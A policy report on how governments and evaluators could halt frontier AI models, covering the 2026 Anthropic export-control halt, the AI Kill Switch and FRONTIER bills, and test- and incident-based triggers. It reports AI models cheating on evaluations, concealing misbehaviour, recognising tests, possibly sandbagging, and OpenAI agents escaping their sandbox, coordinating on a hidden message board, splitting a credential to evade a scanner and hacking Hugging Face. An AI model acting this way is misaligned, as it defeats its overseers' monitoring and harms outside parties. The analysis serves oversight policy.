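Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Kessler testified that the letter did not go through an interagency review and did not need one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter doesn't require their formal approval. A handful of people could therefore make the decision in a day.

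The government published no standard. On 18 June four House members, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026) asks what evidence lay behind the decision, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume. The members had to ask this a week into the halt, so they plainly had no part in the decision.

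Anthropic could apply for a licence, sue or negotiate. It chose to negotiate and sent engineers to Washington. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, so even a successful lawsuit would probably have come too late to shorten the halt.

On 12 June officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. The halt ended when the agencies involved were satisfied, and by then Anthropic had offered more than a fix. Lutnick's final letter, quoted by 9to5Mac, refers to the company's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. The order had no end date and no stated condition for lifting it, which gave officials leverage to obtain these wider promises.

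Amodei had argued days before the letter arrived that the government should be able to block a dangerous deployment. He wanted an outside assessment first and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated on 12 June that it supported such a power under a transparent statutory process, and said the government's action did not meet that standard.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request, without an order. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step". A week later the wider release was still on hold while the company held daily technical talks with officials.

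The informal request to OpenAI was much less disruptive, because no customer lost a model already in use. It was also harder to challenge. A customer could contest Lutnick's letter in court and members of Congress could ask about it, but an informal request gives them very little to work with. OpenAI was not entirely free to refuse either, since the request came two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the voluntary review process that Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June.

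The US executive branch can get models withdrawn quickly at its own discretion. Two of the world's most capable models were offline little more than a day after the warning reached the Treasury, under laws written for other purposes and without a vote or a court order. But enforcement was easy in this case because Anthropic complied within five hours and held the only copies that mattered. A developer that resisted would have been harder to stop, and one that had already published its weights could not have recalled them. The letter also dealt with access to finished models, so the case provides little evidence about whether the same power could halt a training run.

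The episode is even weaker evidence about whether officials with this much discretion stop the right models. Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass when it withdrew Fable 5, which is consistent with either a false alarm or a danger caught early. The model's return doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic strengthened the safeguards first. The government's own test results from before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, if there were any, would be the best evidence of whether the halt was justified.

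## What powers to order a halt do governments have or seek?

No American law written for AI gives an official the power to stop a model, which is why the June letter to Anthropic relied on export controls. The European Union has such a law, and two bills in Congress would create a similar power.

### The European Commission's power

The EU AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it. General-purpose models include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez surveyed the rules on stopping AI in several countries and found no other binding provision that applies to the general-purpose model itself, rather than to a system or service built on it.

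The Act sets few conditions on what the Commission must find before it acts. Article 93 allows it to act where this is "necessary and appropriate". Before asking a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission must have an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article attaches no such condition to a withdrawal, even though that is the more drastic step. A court would probably still ask whether a withdrawal was proportionate, as EU law generally requires, but the Commission has considerable discretion.

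The Act's scientific panel of independent experts may send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to, and the panel itself cannot restrict anything.

The power covers only a model's availability on the European market. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe and still train its successor or use the withdrawn model in its own research. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise to withhold or withdraw a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company decides which risks are acceptable.

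The Act also requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a stop button that lets the person overseeing the system halt it "in a safe state", a phrase the Act doesn't define. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press the button.

### What American law allows

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme with developers. A company could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it doesn't specify who may halt a model. According to Perez, it divides security tasks among five officials without naming a lead, and its one firm enforcement provision directs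 the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such a prosecution would punish the user but wouldn't halt the model. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September recommends internal controls and audits but contains nothing about halting a system.

States have gone further than the federal government on reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents or face a civil penalty. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But neither law gives anyone the power to halt a model, even during an incident.

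Illinois lawmakers passed a third law of this type, SB 315, in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes its purpose as more transparency and accountability for the largest models, which again means disclosure by the company rather than a government power to order a halt.

California considered a stronger rule, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its derivatives and its training run, and to state in advance when they would do so. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

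### Seven binding rules in forty

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and company frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean acts, two Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act.

These powers differ greatly in what they would stop. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless they have good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because so many officials share the power and no dedicated body supports it. Vietnam's agencies can require a company to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Chinese regulators can order a chatbot service to stop if its provider refuses to correct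 a fault, under rules written mainly to control information. The California act, which concerns labelling, requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee alters the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, but this doesn't stop anyone else's copy.

The figure of seven in forty somewhat overstates the shortage. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or company commitments, which one wouldn't expect to contain a binding stop. Without these, the count is seven in eighteen. Perez also includes only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, which leaves out export law, which the US government used in June. His more important finding is that the seven apply to running systems, services or sales, so none of them would clearly let an official halt a training run. None covers the servers an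 AI agent runs on, their chips or their power supply.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July. Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It would apply only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would exempt purely personal, academic or non-commercial use.

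Read literally, the revenue test excludes new models, whose behaviour is the least familiar. A system released this spring earned nothing last year, so the Act would not apply to it until next January at the earliest. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, and could cover new models by treating a company's successive models as one technology.

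Each covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a suspicious account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The bill recognises four kinds, provided they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses):

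- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights

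The Secretary of Homeland Security determines whether an incident has occurred, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The bill sets no standard of proof. The Secretary must report the determination to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

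The bill allows an order only once an incident "has occurred". Strong evidence that one is about to happen would not be enough, nor would a failed safety test, so the bill would do little to prevent incidents.

The Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a complete shutdown. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling a single capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but does not have to try milder measures before severe ones.

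A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies this. The penalty for breaking the rules is up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A year at the higher rate would total $7.3 billion, which would ruin a company that barely meets the revenue test, though the richest developers could afford it for some time. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to take a company to court.

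The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary, who gave the order, has five days to decide, and the petition fails if no decision comes. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

The bill sets no maximum length for an order and no conditions for lifting one, and it does not require the Secretary to justify keeping an order in place. A shutdown could last indefinitely unless the Secretary lifts it or a court intervenes. The June letter to Anthropic was also open-ended.

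### Two cases that test the definitions

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that they cited the breach in support of it. But the bill text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, which may explain why its definitions fit the breach so badly.

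Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) raises two difficulties in applying the bill to the breach. The breach began in an internal evaluation, and the bill excludes structured testing. The breach also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

The government could reasonably argue that the bill's exclusion for red-teaming doesn't apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs by the time they attacked another company. OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define, and that the run was a test throughout. The government would have more difficulty with the revenue test, because no outsider was paying to use the unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took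 part, was on the market by then, but it had earned nothing in 2025 and would fail the revenue test on a literal reading.

Lieu's later argument has the same weakness. He told CNBC on 6 August that the bill had to pass this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). But the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed began in evaluations.

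A good reason to exclude tests is that testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that risked a shutdown whenever they succeeded would have a reason to test less. Congress could protect testing and still cover the Hugging Face breach by counting any incident that affects systems outside the test, whether or not the company has released the model.

The clause on concealment has the opposite problem. Suppose an agent running on a widely sold model splits a password in two so that a security scanner won't notice it, as OpenAI's long-running model did with a login credential. The agent has hidden an action from a monitoring mechanism, so on a plain reading this is a covered incident, even if the password protected nothing of value and nobody was harmed. The company would have to report it, and the Secretary could issue an order. Only the proportionality requirement would then prevent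 a shutdown over a trivial event, and the Secretary would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

A low threshold is defensible because a model that hides small things may also hide large ones, and a rule that waited for damage might apply too late. But these reasons justify requiring a report better than they justify permitting a shutdown. California's law counts deception only when it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and even then requires only a report. The federal bill drops that condition and adds the power to stop the system.

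### The arguments over the bill

Lieu wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Moran says AI will and should keep advancing, and that stewardship means ensuring people can still control it. In another statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu, the sponsors say a graduated response would match the government's tools to an incident's severity, and that preserved records would help people learn from failures.

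The June episode supports their case, since Lutnick's letter gave no reasons. The bill would at least specify who decides and on what grounds, and it would involve Congress and a court afterwards.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports the common objection that strict AI controls could make the United States less competitive by slowing development. This objection has limited force here, since the bill would affect one company at a time and only after an incident. Abuse is a more serious danger, because a Secretary hostile to a company could look for a minor concealment, order a shutdown and leave it in place. Observers already suspected a political motive in June, and one would be just as hard to rule out under this bill.

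The order might also fail to stop an AI agent, because no single firm controls all of it. Perez observes that if the developer stops the model, the agent's program may keep running on another firm's servers and carry out instructions it has already received. The bill's measures cover the model and access to it but not those servers, and the bill sets no sequence for applying the measures.

### The FRONTIER Act

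Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the same day. Most of it concerns safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version describes an emergency power in Section 8 that avoids several weaknesses of the Lieu bill.

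| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| What the order can stop | Running the system, and access to it | Development, deployment or internal use |
| How long it lasts | No limit | 45 days if provisional; 90 days if final, renewable on a fresh finding |
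| Conditions for lifting it | None | The order must state them |
| First appeal | The Secretary reconsiders | An expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order |
| Largest civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations |

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to unreleased models, so OpenAI's prototype would not be exempt on that ground. It is less certain whether the breach met the Act's trigger, a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Such an incident may involve a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face attack had features of both, but the Secretary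 would need to show that the model could cause harm on that scale.

The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which is looser than the word suggests, because a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. A Secretary could use that wording to halt a model long before disaster was near. The expiry dates and the hearing would therefore have to provide much of the restraint on the power.

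The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verification organisation. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then decide whether to issue an order.

Section 8 would also be the only power federal officials could use to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder to repeat the June action under export law, though officials could still claim a different ground, such as keeping a model away from foreign intelligence services. If Congress passed both this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act unchanged, two departments would hold overlapping powers, and a developer could argue in court that Homeland Security had used the wrong one.

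### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill has become law. The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee and has not yet had a vote. Moran is its only cosponsor. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. House Democrats have since elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, which gives the bill a more influential sponsor.

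The FRONTIER Act has broader sponsorship, with three Republicans and three Democrats listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), but its two authors, Trahan and Obernolte, may disagree over state law. The July version would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would displace weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill text was still unpublished a week later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

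Some members of Congress want Congress itself to order a halt. Bills that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. In the House version, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the computing threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Neither bill has left committee.

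Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but they will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto from Trump, whose own order ruled out mandatory licensing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

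## Can test results serve as triggers?

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act only after an incident. Test results could set off a halt before a model has hurt anyone, which is the main reason to use them as triggers. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers already run many evaluations, but a score becomes a trigger only if someone has decided in advance which scores should lead to which responses.

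### From a danger to a cut-off

To build a trigger from test results, someone has to name a danger and choose a measurable proxy for it, since nobody can measure a catastrophe before it happens. The cut-off on that proxy should come before the point where the danger probably begins, to leave a safety margin. The trigger also needs a testing schedule, because a result applies to one model at one time.

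Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* contains a simple example. It uses the pace of progress, compared with the past, as a stand-in for the danger that AI systems speed up AI research until nobody can keep it safe. The author believes a threefold acceleration could be extremely dangerous, partly because progress might become much faster soon afterwards. He therefore recommends that a company pause at a twofold acceleration unless it already has certain protections in place.

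That last condition matters because a high score need not trigger a halt if the safeguards are good enough. The cut-off depends on how much risk the company will accept, and all twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated scored below 25% for stating that level of risk. xAI's draft framework contained specific cut-offs, but the company removed them from the final version. Its Grok 4 model exceeds the draft's limits on cyber tests.

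The testing schedule has to cover models that the public never sees. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Testing only before public release would have missed all three, even though Anthropic's researchers were using such models to build the next ones.

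### What to measure

Capability tests are the closest measure of most of the dangers people worry about. In May 2025 evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help a novice build a biological weapon. This finding triggered stronger safeguards under Anthropic's safety policy, and the company released the model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define tests for warning signs of the next level of danger before training a model at Opus 4's level. By 2025 its policy no longer included those tests, and a spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated.

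Signs of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, are harder to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the faults were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported them. It wrote that it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. A trigger based only on the number of bad acts observed would therefore miss such a model.

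Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, is much easier to measure. A company knows it roughly before a training run starts, so a compute trigger could stop a model before it exists. But compute is becoming a poorer guide to capability. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. Compute therefore seems better suited to deciding which models to test than which to halt. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed another measure taken from training, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could help developers compare their pace, but it doesn't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

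The fourth candidate is the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's threshold is the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

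thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the findings that METR published on 5 November. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Benchmark scores alone gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its line already. Staff using the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, which shows how far apart two measures of "acceleration" can be. With a cut-off at 2 and a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, even an unusually thorough investigation couldn't settle whether the trigger had fired.

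### Coordinated pausing

An early design for a test-based halt came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, in 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, wanted one developer's bad result to stop similar work everywhere. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses the development and release of similar models, restricts access to those already in use and publishes no related research.
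3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds protections, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Developers resume only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

Other developers could hear the news from the company itself, from a public announcement, or from a third party such as a shared auditor or a regulator. Alaga and Schuett see an advantage in using a third party, because competitors who agree among themselves to stop work may violate US or EU competition law.

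Restarting could require a better result than would have avoided the pause, on harder and more varied tests. If each company decided for itself, most would probably want to restart before the company whose model had failed. A vote among them would bring back the competition problem, so the auditor or regulator might have to decide. Restarting could also be dangerous because developers who had spent the pause improving their methods on small models could make a sudden leap once they had their full computing power back.

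Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of a pausing scheme, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. They wanted a legal requirement eventually, but thought that a single auditor working for all the developers came close to the best compromise between what was desirable and achievable. They recognised that companies might abuse the scheme by seeking a pause to catch up with competitors or, if they were ahead, by triggering one to hold back their rivals.

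They did not specify what score counts as failing or how alike two models must be before both have to stop. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they find "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but the experts did not have to say how dangerous was sufficient.

Since 2023 developers have widely adopted the first step, and many have adopted a weak form of the second, promising that they "may consider" a pause. Developers have also tried part of the shared-auditor idea. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But no developer is known to have given an auditor the power to make it pause.

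The nearest thing to the third step came last summer, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic halted some of its own work in response. But an incident prompted the halt, and no agreement required Anthropic to respond.

### A 40-hour trigger and three scores

Even an agreed cut-off can give different results for the same model, as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR uses a set of software tasks to measure a model's "50% time horizon". It records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean the model can run for ten hours without stopping.

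Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The evaluators calculated the horizon under three scoring rules. Suppose that a law required a halt at 40 hours:

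| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does a 40-hour trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports three estimates for Sol. The lowest would make it roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of them a robust measurement.

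A law could specify in advance how to score attempts in which the model cheats, which would at least prevent the company and the regulator from arguing about it afterwards. But each scoring rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with abilities it never showed. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The best rule probably depends on the danger the trigger is meant to detect. A model that breaks into the test environment has demonstrated skill at hacking, but the break-in is much weaker evidence that it can automate research.

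METR based its assessment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied, rather than on the time horizon. It concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research tasks, and it did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research. Under two of the three scoring rules, the 40-hour trigger would therefore have halted a model that METR did not think posed that danger.

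### When a low score misleads

Sol's scores were at least obviously unreliable. A low score that looks sound is more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to question it.

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible, but they thought the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the assessment of its behaviour. They also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so they thought it might have missed more. Three months later, METR observed that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

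A model could also do badly on a test on purpose. METR looked for this when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped the evaluators conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave them more confidence that the results were not misleading. These checks are useful, but they work only if the model's written reasoning reveals its intentions and the company's answers are honest. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train models against their written reasoning, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions.

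Tests also become too easy. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In June, there were still too few of these long tasks to give a firm figure for Sol once the evaluators had discarded attempts that involved cheating. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (astrangeattractor) adds that tests of AI research skill don't show how much of that research AI systems do.

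*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that a laboratory can speed up its research by automating parts of the work, even if no model can complete a project alone. METR's findings at Anthropic support this. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance and less from fully autonomous contributions. A trigger set to fire when a model could do research by itself might not have fired even as the pace of progress doubled.

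Getting a model to show its full ability, which researchers call elicitation, takes good tools, careful instructions and a lot of computing power. An outsider without these may record a low score for a very capable model. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, estimates that the companies have something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The figure is rough, but an evaluator with a small budget can't observe everything a company can do with the same model.

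A developer may also control which results become public. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the acceleration of its AI development, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR could still say that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that few people can judge how convincing METR's evidence is.

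Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The risk of helping others go faster is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from an official who has to decide whether the company has crossed its line, since that official could read them in confidence.

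### Designing around bad measurements

The obvious remedy for an uncertain measurement is a wider safety margin, and the Anthropic case gives some idea of how wide it must be. Under Forethought's proposal, a company would pause at a twofold acceleration because a threefold one could be extremely dangerous. METR's best estimate for Anthropic was about 2, but METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 3. With that much uncertainty, a company could already have reached threefold when the trigger fired. A cut-off of 1.5 would be safer, but the trigger would also have fired sooner. thezvi notes that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

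Several different tests are harder to fool than one. Alaga and Schuett suggest secret test questions, undisclosed methods and long tests in which people take part, all of which make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass. They also think that several auditors would find more kinds of failure than one, though the auditors would have trouble agreeing on a common cut-off. If one failed test is enough for a halt, every added test brings another chance of a false alarm, but requiring most tests to fail means that a dangerous skill detected by only one won't trigger a halt. A model that can recognise tests in general may also recognise all of them.

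Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to hope for a low score, but they need the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports of its model evaluations. METR produced only three without the developer's involvement, all on DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. When METR evaluated Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

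Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who may see more if there are enough of them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organization struggles to hire enough researchers.

A more radical remedy is to treat "we cannot rule it out" as a positive result, so that a model doesn't pass merely because a test failed to find a danger. OpenAI treated Astra's cyber capability this way in August. This rule would largely end the dispute about scoring Sol, because even the strictest method gives an interval that reaches 40 hours, so the trigger would fire in all three cases.

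The rule gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, since an inconclusive result would now count against them. But worse tests would also lead to more halts, including for models that evaluators consider safe on other evidence. A halt could also be very hard to end, because if a model can recognise tests, nobody may be able to rule the danger out. For now, "cannot rule out" is therefore a better trigger for a limited step, such as tighter security or a short pause while outsiders examine the model, than for an open-ended halt.

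## Can incidents serve as triggers?

People who dislike a test result can dispute the test, since it only predicts what a model might do. An incident is harder to dispute because the model has already done something, leaving logs and sometimes victims, and the public often hears about it. But an incident trigger works only after a system has done harm or come close to it, which may be too late for the worst dangers.

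How late an incident trigger fires depends on what counts as an incident. A harm threshold requires damage of a stated size, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's ten deaths or $100 million. A near-miss trigger requires only an event that could have done damage. A pattern trigger fires after enough small events, none of which would justify a halt alone.

These categories are less clear-cut than they sound. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on AI agents that escape control during training or testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, and a near miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Under these definitions, an agent that escapes its sandbox has caused a control incident even if it harms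 nobody, though many people would call that a near miss.

### Who knew what, and when

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is the best test case. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) describes it as the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish. OpenAI also published the dates on which its staff saw warning signs.

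In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on an improvised message board, although they were supposed to work separately. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission. Around then, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others going online.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a cyber evaluation, and the people on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Another alert on 5 July led responders to find that someone or something had taken administrator control of a server in the research environment. OpenAI took the server offline, tightened its controls and restarted its cyber evaluations two days later. The leaders handling incidents did not yet know that the agents had a message board or why it mattered.

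The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI's responders found credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

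Outside scrutiny took longer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the missed signals of May and June. A panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly issued a brief on the breach on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack.

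### When each trigger would have fired

| Trigger | Earliest date | Who held the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see agents outside their permitted environment | About 26 May | One team at OpenAI |
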